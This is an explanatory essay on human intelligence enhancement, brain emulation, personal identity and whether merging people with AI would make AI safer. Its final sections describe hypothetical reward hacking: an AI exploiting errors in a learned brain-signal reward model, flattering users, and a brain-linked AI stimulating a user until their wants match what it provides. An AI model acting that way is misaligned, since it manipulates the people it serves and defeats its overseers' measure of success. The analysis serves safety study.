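Iterated embryo selection could raise intelligence by fitting several generations of breeding into a few years of laboratory work. Scientists would choose the highest-scoring embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would repeat the process and implant only the last generation. Each round creates new combinations of genetic variants, so repeated selection can produce larger gains than choosing once from a larger group. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, but thought that eggs and sperm made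 from stem cells could allow very large changes.

The missing step is making human eggs and sperm reliably from stem cells. Researchers have bred mice this way, but nobody has reported a human birth. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first one in the 2030s. Repeated selection would then need its own safety research. Breeding from a few donors would bring together harmful recessive genes, so scientists would have to start with many donors or use some of the selection to remove those genes. The children might be only distantly related to the people who raised them. The largest predicted gains also assume that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond the range of anyone who has ever lived, which nobody can check in advance.

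### Editing embryos

Gene editing would let scientists add favourable variants that neither parent carries. It would also make the loss of an embryo during IVF matter less, because every embryo could receive the same edits.

Children have already been born from edited embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He changed one gene and was not trying to affect intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the effect of a typical useful variant at about 0.2 IQ points and assumes that scientists could safely make about five edits. Many variants in a polygenic score have no effect of their own and merely sit near one that does, so perhaps only one edit in ten would do anything:

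5 edits × 0.2 points × 0.1 = 0.1 IQ points

Even if scientists knew exactly which variants to change, the gain would be only 1 point. A gain of 15 points would take at least 75 correct edits, and each edit would add to the risk of damaging the DNA elsewhere.

Better tools could overturn this estimate. In 2019 researchers raised the number of edits in a single cell from about 60 to about 2,600, but they were editing a sequence that repeats throughout the genome, which is much easier than editing thousands of different sites. *Embryo Editing*, an older analysis, says that a 2025 paper by Visscher and colleagues has superseded it. The 2025 paper models how editing several variants at once could reduce the risk of common diseases, but it does not show that anyone can do this safely in an embryo. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*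 that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away". His company sells embryo selection, so he has an interest in that view, but no result in humans contradicts it.

Scientists might eventually write a whole genome from scratch, which would remove the limit on how many changes they could make. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* extrapolated from falling costs that making a human genome might cost $10 million to $30 million by around 2035. Scientists would still have to show that an embryo with the synthetic DNA would develop normally.

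### Editing adult brains

Gene editing that worked in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed sending gene editors into the brain to change many intelligence-related variants at once.

Doctors can already deliver genes to the human brain. In 2024 the FDA approved a treatment for AADC deficiency, a rare inherited disorder in which cells lack an essential enzyme. Surgeons inject the brain with a virus that carries a working copy of one gene. Using gene editing to raise intelligence would require hundreds of precise changes in a large share of the brain's neurons, and no trial has shown that it can work.

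Editing adults also raises problems that editing embryos does not. A clinic can test an edited embryo and discard it if something has gone wrong, but it cannot replace an adult's damaged neurons. The immune system may attack the virus or the editor. Many of the variants probably have their effect while the brain is forming, so changing them at the age of 30 might achieve little. Animal research could show how large this last problem is, but it is a poor guide to improvements in abstract reasoning.

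### Drugs and brain stimulation

Stimulants have the best evidence in healthy adults, but their effects are small. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials and found that methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance on mental tests by about 0.21 standard deviations, mainly by helping people recall information and sustain attention. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and dextroamphetamine had no clear benefit. These effects end when the drug wears off.

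Alignment research is also much harder than a memory test, and stimulants may not help with hard problems. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers all three drugs and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a bag's weight limit. Compared with when they took a placebo, the volunteers worked longer and made more moves on the drugs, but their solutions were worse on average.

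Electrical stimulation through the scalp can help older adults remember word lists, but there is much weaker evidence that it improves reasoning in healthy young people. Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions of direct-current stimulation, a common method, and found no reliable effect on thinking in healthy adults. Repeated sessions might do more, but no drug or stimulator has produced a lasting rise in general intelligence. The methods that could help existing researchers are therefore very weak, and those that might have much larger effects work only on people who have not yet been born.

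### Twenty years to grow up

A child conceived in 2027 will be 20 in about 2048. If they then spend seven years on university and a doctorate, they will begin independent research in about 2055. Iterated selection would take longer. If the first child produced this way were conceived in 2036, they would turn 20 in about 2057.

The fastest forecasts leave no time to make people more intelligent first. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. A child conceived in 2027 would be about one at the end of 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, though a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast.

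Forecasters on Metaculus expected somewhat slower progress. In July 2026, their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires one system to pass a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests. The second adds programming problems, the assembly of a complicated model car, and a long conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person. Neither requires a machine that could take over alignment research or threaten humanity, but by October 2032 the child would be about four.

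The slow forecasts use a stricter definition of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, and "superforecasters" with excellent records, when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median answer of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming it happens before 2100. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent. Half of that chance falls by 2050, so their answers imply very roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by then and a 60 per cent chance that a child conceived in 2027 would reach their early twenties first. But the institute also says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

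Given these dates, the proposal depends heavily on a halt. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, governments would have to hold it back for about 16 years until the first selected children turned 20, and for more than 20 years until those children could begin independent research. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that lasts as long as necessary, so their plan is consistent. But it requires governments to maintain a global ban for a generation, through changes of leadership and while computers continue to improve.

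Supporters can reply that the work is worth starting anyway because nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. If the slow forecasts are right, or if governments do agree on a halt, each year of delay in starting would push the results back by a year. Research on making eggs from stem cells would also help infertile couples, so it would not be wasted if AI came first. This is a good argument for funding the research, whatever one thinks of the separate objections to designing children, but a much weaker one for relying on augmentation. Even a 60 per cent chance of having enough time leaves a 40 per cent chance of having no abler researchers when they are needed.

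Without a halt, enhancement might make matters worse. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was unsure whether iterated selection would help. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) suggested that smarter people might be wiser and more likely to make AI safe, but might also speed up AI development, because building AI is easier to divide among many researchers than making it safe. A research ban would reduce that danger while it lasted. If the ban collapsed just as the first enhanced generation finished university, AI companies could hire them too.

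## Would a person survive being merged with or copied into a machine?

Embryo selection would produce new people and implants would add to existing ones, but whole brain emulation would replace the brain with a computer model. Someone who hopes to outlive their body this way, or to think at a computer's speed, needs the model to think as they do. They also need it to be them, or at least to preserve whatever makes survival worth wanting. So far, engineers have only partly emulated the brain of a fruit fly. The question of survival comes up before human emulation is possible, because it also applies to people who replace only part of their brain.

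### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap that researchers still take as their starting point. It has four main steps:

1. Technicians preserve a brain and scan it in enough detail to show where its cells meet.
2. Software traces each cell through the images, finds the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another, and works out the cell's type.
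3. Programmers give each cell equations that describe how it responds to the signals it receives.
4. A computer runs the equations, together with a simulated body and surroundings that supply sensations and respond to movements.

Sandberg and Bostrom argued that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how the whole brain works. A program that imitates an old games console can run games its programmer has never played, because it only has to reproduce what the console's parts do. Similarly, a brain emulator would need a complete record of the brain's parts and the rules for how each responds to the others. The argument assumes that a computer can calculate, in a reasonable time, everything relevant that a brain does.

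An emulation reproduces the internal processes that cause behaviour, while a simulation may match only the results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably produce a plausible invention. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone. Even a convincing chatbot imitation of a dead relative is therefore not an early form of uploading. An emulation need not do exactly what the original would have done, since brains are noisy and small differences can grow. Sandberg and Bostrom require only that its behaviour stay within the range of what the original might have done.

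### Maps of flies, mice and a speck of human brain

Researchers usually cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes to see single synapses. The first complete wiring map, or connectome, was of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 a large consortium published a connectome of a female fruit fly's brain. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Maps of mammal brains still cover only tiny pieces.

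| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly, brain | about 139,000 | 50 to 130 million |
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 124 million |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 523 million |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | 150 million |
| Human, whole brain (no map exists) | about 86 billion | 100 trillion or more |

Synapse totals depend on what researchers count. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports about 130 million in the female fly, but models built from the same map use about 50 million. For the male, Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 124 million connections, while *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports 312 million sites where a neuron receives a signal. The male map took seven microscopes 13 months, and people then spent an estimated 44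 person-years correcting the software's tracing.

The fragment of human brain is about 0.00007 per cent of a whole brain. Its digital reconstruction takes up 1.4 million gigabytes, according to Diario Las Américas' *Podremos copiar tu cerebro*, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 a neuron for the worm and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is much more hopeful. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report had estimated that a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and at least $7 billion, almost all of it to pay people to check the tracing. The Asimov Press essay now estimates about five years and $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue until a light microscope shows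 its connections, mark neurons in distinct colours, and leave much of the checking to AI. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so at the same cost per neuron a human brain would take

86 billion × ($100 million / 70 million) ≈ $123 billion

That is within reach of a few rich governments, but nobody has yet mapped a mouse at the lower price.

### What the map leaves out

A connectome records which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. It does not record how strongly one neuron affects another, so modellers use the number of synapses as a rough substitute. It also omits how connections change as an animal learns. It does not show the amounts or effects of chemicals such as dopamine, which can make the same circuit behave quite differently. Existing maps can also miss gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. For someone who wants to be copied, the strengths of the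 connections matter most, because most neuroscientists think brains store memories largely by changing them.

Researchers could estimate some of the missing values by recording a living brain. In the best mammalian example, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, a team recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched images, then mapped the same tissue. But nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the record at about 80 per cent of the brain in young zebrafish and about 1 per cent in mice. Because they see physical limits to recording a whole mammalian brain, they want scientists to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. Scientists cannot yet do this, and a human emulation would probably depend on it.

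### Simulated flies

The start-up Eon Systems attracted millions of views in March 2026 with a virtual fly that walked to food, cleaned its antennae and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy". According to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a review in a Russian science newspaper, that figure came from an earlier study of a brain model with no body. In that study, 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and antennal grooming could be tested, and 91 per cent of those were right. That result is impressive for a model that gives every neuron the same simple equation, but it does not measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

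Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious than the announcement. The brain model sends a few signals, such as "turn" or "go forward", to separate software that engineers had trained to walk like a fly. The team set by hand how strongly each signal affected the body, and what the fly saw had little effect on what it did. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that such a body can make almost any input look like natural behaviour. Scientists at the University of Washington showed this worry is reasonable when they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body through a small trained network, and the fly walked convincingly.

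Two preprints from late 2026 used less of this help. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, joined 172,433 model neurons to a simulated body by two fixed rules, without any training. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, it reached 18 per cent. In tests without the body, though, only 7 of 15 known pathways fully passed. One failed until the team added a gap junction by hand.

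Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt that navigation system and concluded that a hand-written rule did the navigating, while the network supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was. The two results are compatible, because shuffling the connections could spoil that number. In his own simulations of a male and a female fly, the wiring could make the fly extend its mouthparts towards sugar and resist a push on its leg, but could not coordinate its six legs or keep it stable in the air.

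None of these models reproduces anything a particular fly had learned, and a person would want an upload to preserve what they had learned. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The Asimov Press essay and the Allen Institute both predict a human emulation within a few decades, but this is a guess, since nobody has fully demonstrated the technology in an insect.

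### Three views of survival

If engineers overcame all these obstacles, would the result be the same person? The workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap deliberately avoided this question. Philosophers have three main answers.

On the bodily view, people are living organisms, and they survive as long as the organism does. In Eric Olson's version, even someone who has permanently lost all thought still exists while their body lives. Others hold that only the brain has to survive.

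The psychological-continuity view, which goes back to John Locke, holds that people survive if their memories, intentions and character carry on in someone later. These links can overlap, so a woman of 80 who has forgotten being six can still be the same person if she remembers being 40 and at 40 she remembered being six. Supporters disagree about whether the links must run through the same brain.

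Derek Parfit, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, argued that identity is not what matters in survival. His main argument imagines surgeons moving each half of his brain into a different body, on the assumption that either half could support his whole mental life:

1. If only one half survived the operation, Parfit would survive.
2. If both did, two people would wake up with his memories and character, and he could not be identical to both, since they are not identical to each other.
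3. He has no reason to think that he is one of them and not the other, so he is neither.
4. His relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other half had failed.
5. Survival in the first case was as good as ordinary survival, so this is about as good, even though he no longer exists.

Parfit concluded that psychological connection and continuity are what a person should care about, whatever causes them and however many people have them. Someone who holds the bodily view will reject the first premise if they think a person goes where the whole organism goes. Others reject the fourth, because they think it matters to a person that nobody else has an equal claim to their future.

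### An added chip

Suppose a surgeon implants a chip that improves someone's memory, without removing any brain tissue. On the bodily view the person survives, because their body and brain continue to live. On the psychological view they also survive, provided that most of their memories and character stay connected to those they had before. Parfit would add that this connection comes in degrees, so a chip that turned a timid person reckless overnight would preserve less of what matters than one that helped them remember names.

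The philosopher Susan Schneider accepts that people could add some chips safely. Her objection is to the thorough merger that some advocates want, in which electronics gradually take over the brain's work. According to Robitzki, in *Scientist*, she wrote in the *Financial Times* that "there will be a point at which you end your life", which she calls "brain drain". Her case, which she develops in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, runs roughly as follows:

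1. A thorough merger would replace the parts of the brain that support consciousness.
2. Nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness. If they can't, the person's experience will end, even if the body goes on talking.
3. If the chips are conscious, the enhanced mind may still differ so much from the original that it belongs to someone else.
4. So people who merge with AI may end their own lives while trying to improve them.

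Schneider particularly criticises the idea that a person is a pattern of information. Many supporters of uploading rely on this idea, because a pattern can move from neurons to silicon. But enhancement deliberately changes the pattern, so these supporters must explain how much can change before the person is gone. A pattern can also exist in two places at once, which a person apparently can't.

Trent McConaghy rejects her third premise when he says that a merged mind is "all still you". Parfit would reject the idea that there must be a point at which the person ends. A cautious person could avoid the first premise by adding electronics and leaving the brain intact, but this works only as long as the brain lives, so it offers no way to outlive the body.

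Schneider's second premise establishes only a risk, so her talk of suicide goes further than her argument supports. But a substantial risk is still a strong reason to refuse irreversible surgery. The size of the risk depends on whether silicon can be conscious.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that it can. In a 1995 paper, *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one:

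1. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the neuron it replaces would have done.
2. The person's behaviour therefore never changes, including everything they say about what they see and feel.
3. If the finished silicon brain had no experience, then experience must either have vanished at a single replacement or faded over many.
4. It would be very odd if one neuron among billions made all the difference.
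5. If experience faded, then halfway through the person would see dull pink where they used to see bright red, yet would sincerely insist that the red was as vivid as ever. A rational person with nothing wrong with their thinking would be completely mistaken about their own experience.
6. That is also very hard to believe, so experience probably persists.

John Searle rejected the connection between what people experience and what they do. He imagined a patient who goes blind as chips replace his neurons and is horrified to hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replied that the horror would be a new thought, and that nothing in the brain could produce it because the chips work exactly as the neurons did. Searle could answer that this assumes a thought is just a brain process of the right functional kind, which he denies.

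Supporters of integrated information theory, Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, accept the possibility that Chalmers, in his fifth step, finds hard to believe. They think consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, so two systems that behave identically can differ in what they experience. According to the theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no experience even while running a perfect emulation, but a brain rebuilt from chips wired together like neurons might have as much as the original. Someone who accepted the theory would therefore care a great deal about what hardware their upload ran on.

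Peter Godfrey-Smith questions the first step. Neurons respond to chemicals that drift between cells and to electrical fields across the tissue, and their activity is closely linked to keeping themselves alive. A chip that matched a neuron in all these respects might have to be very similar to a living cell. Wiring maps omit much of this biology, so the objection would weaken if emulations of small animals worked without it.

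Chalmers's argument makes it hard to deny that an exact replacement would be conscious. But people who want to keep pace with AI need chips that do something neurons can't, which would change how they think and behave. The argument gives them much less assurance, because a change in their experience could then show up in what they say.

Schneider suggests an experiment in which doctors would replace a small region of a patient's brain with a chip and ask the patient whether any experience had disappeared. David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel object that a chip that preserved the region's function would also preserve the patient's answers, whether or not it preserved the experience. If so, the answers could not show whether any experience had been lost.

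Even if experience continued, it might not be the same person's. On the psychological view it would be, since the person's memories and character continue. If a person has to keep their living brain, they die during the replacement, though supporters of that view may be unable to say when. Olson's version could allow a person to survive having the thinking parts of their brain replaced with silicon, because the organism would still be alive, but not having their whole body replaced. Parfit thought it was a mistake to search for an exact moment, because once we know which cells the surgeons have replaced and how far the person's psychology continues, there is no further fact about whether it is "really" the same person.

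Many people find gradual replacement less frightening than a sudden copy, partly because the body also replaces its materials. The comparison is weaker for the brain, because most neurons in the cortex last a lifetime. These neurons do replace their own molecules, but with molecules of the same kind.

### A copy with the original still alive

If a scan did no harm, a computer could run the copy while the original walked home. Existing methods could not do this, because they destroy the tissue they map. The case is useful because it separates making a copy from killing the original, whereas a destructive scan does both at once.

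On the bodily view, the original is the person, and the copy is someone else with the same memories. The psychological view is harder to apply, because the copy continues the earlier person's memories and character as fully as the surviving original does. Most of its supporters therefore add a rule that a person cannot continue as two people. Taken strictly, this rule would mean that the original stops existing when the copy starts, which is absurd if the original has felt nothing. Supporters can avoid this by giving priority to psychological continuity that has its normal cause, a living brain. But then it is hard to see why a copy should count as the person when the original has died.

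Parfit imagined almost exactly this case, in which he steps into a scanner on Earth, speaks to his replica on Mars, and then learns that the scan has damaged his heart and he will die within days. The replica would love his family and finish his book. Parfit thought that having such a replica was about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted that this was hard to believe. The man on Earth would still have a few days of experiences that the replica would never share, and most people in his place would be afraid.

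In a 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers set out arguments for and against the view that a person survives uploading. If a copy is not the same person while the original is alive, killing the original can hardly make it the same person, which suggests that a scan that destroys the brain kills the person. But if someone survives having 1 per cent of their brain replaced each month, they presumably also survive if surgeons replace 1 per cent each day, or each second, and the fastest version looks much like destruction followed by copying. Accepting both arguments requires finding a difference between very fast replacement and copying. One candidate is that during replacement the old and new parts work together as one mind, even if only briefly. Chalmers thought gradual replacement was the safest way to upload.

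The copy's own testimony would not help show whether the original person had survived. The copy would remember choosing the scan and feel sure that it had survived, whether or not it was right. Positive reports from a company's customers would therefore not be evidence that people survive its destructive scans.

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought society would adapt to immortality more easily than to copying. He was commenting on the businessman Dmitry Itskov's plan to move human minds into artificial bodies. Once minds are digital, people could edit them, run several versions or restore one from a backup, and Armstrong thought nothing had prepared a society built around individual identity for this. Two copies would each remember earning the same savings and marrying the same person.

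Emulation could therefore succeed as humanity's response to AI even if the people who chose it did not survive. Copies might carry human values into the future, as Strad suggested merged AI could. People who want to see that future themselves need the psychological view to be true, with no rule that excludes copies, or need to agree with Parfit that it doesn't matter whether the view is true.

### Otto's notebook

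Some philosophers think that people have been merging with their tools all along. In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and Chalmers describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address and sets off too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga:

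1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because the information was stored where she could use it.
2. Otto's notebook stores the same information and guides his actions in the same way.
3. If a process would count as part of thinking when it happened inside the head, it should also count when it happens outside.
4. So Otto also believed it before he looked, and the notebook is part of his mind.

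Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also wrote down its contents because he had accepted them. They did not mean that every book on a shelf is part of its owner's mind.

Clark later applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that people are natural hybrids who have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fears about AI weakening the mind resemble Plato's worries about writing. He cites evidence that human Go players became more inventive after a program beat the best of them. But he wants people to learn when to trust these systems, which he compares to hygiene.

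If Clark is right, people can merge with machines without surgery, and someone who does most of their thinking with a chatbot may already have an enlarged mind. Altman's remark that the merge began with phones would then be literally true for some users.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse relying on something with making it part of oneself. A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but the pencil does none of the reasoning. Adams and Aizawa accept the comparison between Otto and Inga only in part, because human memory has features that a notebook lacks. Inga's memories change as she learns other things, and they come to mind without her looking for them. Otto has to read his entries as he would read a street sign.

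A chatbot is also less like Otto's notebook than it first appears. It is nearly always available, but it produces sentences the user has never accepted, and a sensible user checks them. The company that runs it can also change its behaviour overnight. An assistant that stored only the user's own notes and returned them unchanged would meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions much better, though it would add far less to what the user could do.

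The extended mind thesis also has little bearing on survival. If Otto lost his notebook, he would lose many of his beliefs, but he would still be Otto. For a person to survive the death of their brain through a tool, the tool would have to hold most of their memories and character and keep using them without the brain, which no notebook or chatbot does.

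## Would joining people to AI make AI safer?

Whether merging people with AI would make AI safer matters even to people who would never have an implant. There are four separate arguments that it would. The first is that an AI linked to a person would share that person's interests. The second is that brain signals would show an AI what people want better than their words and choices do. Some researchers also expect AI trained on brain data to think more like people, and others expect people who work closely with AI to do better alignment research. The last argument is the most plausible, and it doesn't require a connection to the brain.

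### A link does not change an AI's goals

Altman hoped that an AI would have no reason to act against people if it was part of them. But a link between a brain and an AI only carries information, and the AI's goals come mostly from its training. For example, when a Neuralink participant gave Grok orders through his implant, this did not change how xAI had trained Grok to respond to them.

An AI that could run only while its user was alive would have a reason to keep that person alive. It might still not share the person's interests, just as a parasite can harm the host it needs to survive. The dependence would also be hard to maintain because software can run on another computer. Merging could give an AI better goals only if developers used the link to train it.

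### What brain signals could add

Developers already train AI on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict the ratings. Developers then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026), who works for a neurotechnology company, proposes recording the raters' brain activity as well. He calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain. He reasons that since everything people write or choose comes from their brain activity, recordings might contain useful information that their behaviour doesn't show. For example, a rater might give two answers the same mark but be confident about one and hesitant about the other. Developers could then give the confident rating more weight, or look more closely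 at answers that surprised people.

In simplified form, training would favour answers with a high value of

score = predicted rating + α × brain signal − β × departure from the original model

The brain signal is a single number meant to measure how much the person values the answer, and α sets how much it counts. The last term, which ordinary RLHF also uses, discourages large changes to the model. Suppose answer A has a predicted rating of 0.8 and a brain signal of −0.5, while answer B has 0.7 and +0.3. If α is 0.2 and the last term is the same for both, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.76, so the brain signal has reversed the raters' stated preference.

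That reversal is an improvement only if the signal is a better guide than the rating, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is. The ventral striatum, one of the regions that interests Donoso most, responds to expected rewards but lies deep in the brain. EEG is cheap enough to add to a rating session but mainly records the cortex. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, can reach deeper regions, but raters would have to lie still in an expensive scanner. Even a clear recording is hard to interpret, because the same region can become active for different reasons.

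People also don't always want what their brains find rewarding. The brain of someone trying to give up smoking may respond strongly to a cigarette, but what they say is a better guide to what they want on reflection. An AI trained on reward signals could learn to flatter people or feed their cravings. If a rater misses a mistake in an answer, their brain may contain no sign of it. This matters a great deal for advanced AI, because people may not be able to recognise its mistakes.

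Donoso expects to scan people's responses to only some answers. Another model would learn from those recordings to predict the signal for new answers. The AI could then learn to exploit errors in that model's predictions, as it can already exploit errors in predicted ratings.

Nobody has tested the full method. Donoso calls his paper theoretical and says his proposals still need experiments. The closest test he cites is a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, who used EEG to bring an image-generating model's outputs closer to people's preferences. Earlier experiments used EEG signals of reward and error to train robots. These results suggest that brain signals can carry usable information about preferences, but they don't show that using those signals gives an AI safer goals.

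### Would AI trained on brain data think like a person?

Donoso's second method, "chain of thought from human brain", targets AI reasoning. Many AI models work through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought. With this method, a person would consider a possible next step while a scanner recorded activity in brain regions involved in planning and control. A signal suggesting the step was unreliable would lower its score. If every available step scored badly, the AI could go back and try another approach.

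The method is hard to use on problems that take days to reason through, because people can't spend days in a scanner. Donoso suggests breaking long problems into short ones, but admits that what researchers learn from short tasks may not apply to longer ones. He also says nobody knows how much brain data a large model would need, or how easily it would learn the quirks of the few people scanned. Some experiments improved language or hearing models with brain data from only six or eight people, but on narrow tasks.

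Developers could cheaply add to their data by using existing models to generate artificial brain recordings, but these can add little information about how people reason if the original scans did not capture it.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a research roadmap, also lists training AI on brain data as a possible route to safety. Another proposal is to use brain activity and behaviour to infer the goals the brain pursues as it learns. The roadmap warns that some of the most valuable approaches are infeasible today because neuroscientists lack the data and tools.

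Even if the training worked, an AI could learn to predict human brain signals without reasoning as humans do. If it did reason more like a human, people might find it easier to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. But people deceive and dominate one another, so an AI that thought like a person could still behave badly. The training could also make AI more powerful, which would be a drawback if its goals were still wrong. Donoso hopes that it would improve reasoning and perhaps open a path to superintelligence.

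### Cyborgism

In 2023 Nicholas Kees and a researcher who writes as Janus proposed Cyborgism, a way of joining people to AI without any brain data. It aimed to speed up alignment research. Researchers would use language models as tools for thought while making all the decisions about direction themselves.

Kees and Janus preferred models trained only to predict text. Such a model can continue almost any piece of writing in many ways, but it tends to drift because it has no steady purpose. Most developers treated this as a fault and tried to turn the models into agents that could pursue goals. Kees and Janus thought this would bring dangerous AI closer, so they wanted a person to supply the purpose instead.

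Their main example was Loom, a program that displays several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. The researcher chooses a promising branch, edits it or cuts it short, and asks for more continuations from there. After many rounds, the text may contain ideas that neither the researcher nor the model would have produced alone, although only the researcher has been steering. With practice, the researcher also learns to predict how the model will respond.

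Kees and Janus acknowledged that better tools for thinking would help people building powerful AI as well as people trying to make it safe. They also recognized that records of a researcher's choices would be ideal for training an agent to make those choices without the researcher. They were prepared to keep their tools private or abandon the project if it became too dangerous.

Two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, took up the idea in 2023, according to *the compleat cybornaut*, an introduction to the subject. The project also produced Pantheon, an experimental interface that mixes the user's thoughts with AI-generated ones. But Kees and Janus had admitted that their evidence was mostly anecdotal, and no controlled trial appears to have settled whether the method works. Janus had found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was little direct help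 with alignment research but very useful for learning how such models behave.

AI companies have mostly gone the other way and built agents that work alone. One reason is speed. If a researcher's own thinking takes up half the time in a project, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace:

1 / 0.5 = 2

Supporters of Cyborgism can reply that keeping a person in control requires accepting this drawback. Their method may still suit some alignment research as long as people remain better than AI at choosing research directions. But Loom runs on an ordinary screen, so the case for using it doesn't support implants.

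### When the AI can change what its user wants

A device that both reads and stimulates the brain could do a great deal of good. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an MIT paper, predicts that AI systems connected to the brain will be among the most transformative uses of AI within a decade, partly because they could continually adjust brain activity in patients whose disorders resist other treatment. But Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) warn that the AI and the brain would then influence each other. This could undermine the whole idea of using brain signals to keep AI loyal, because the AI could alter the wants that it is supposed to serve:

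1. The device records brain activity, from which the AI estimates how satisfied the user is.
2. The AI chooses what to do next, which may include stimulating the brain.
3. The stimulation changes the user's mood, attention or desires.
4. The device records the changed activity, and the AI treats it as new evidence of what the user wants.
5. The AI repeats whatever raised its estimate of satisfaction. The brain also adapts to repeated stimulation, so the next round begins with slightly different wants.

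Suppose a user wants one hour of entertainment a day and the AI provides three. If developers score the AI on the gap between what the user wants and what they get, the gap starts at two hours. The AI can close it by providing two hours less or by stimulating the user until they want all three, and both earn a perfect score. The second result can happen without anyone intending it, because AI systems often meet their targets in unexpected ways.

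The user might not notice the AI's influence. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the AI could act within milliseconds and on signals that never reach awareness. Users also can't inspect their own neurons to check whether a decoder read them correctly, the way a typist can check the screen for a wrong letter. People are also prone to choice blindness, in which they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another option and then give reasons for choosing that option. A person whose desires had changed would judge the change by their new desires, and might sincerely approve of it.

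Today's devices could do little of this, because brain stimulation is still too crude to create a specific desire. Some consumer sleep headbands already form a simple loop by recording EEG and playing sounds in response, but this doesn't show that they change what people want. Apps that learn from what holds people's attention create a slower loop through the screen. The danger would grow as stimulation became more precise, and people who want a closer merger are hoping for that same precision.

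### AI systems that nobody has merged with

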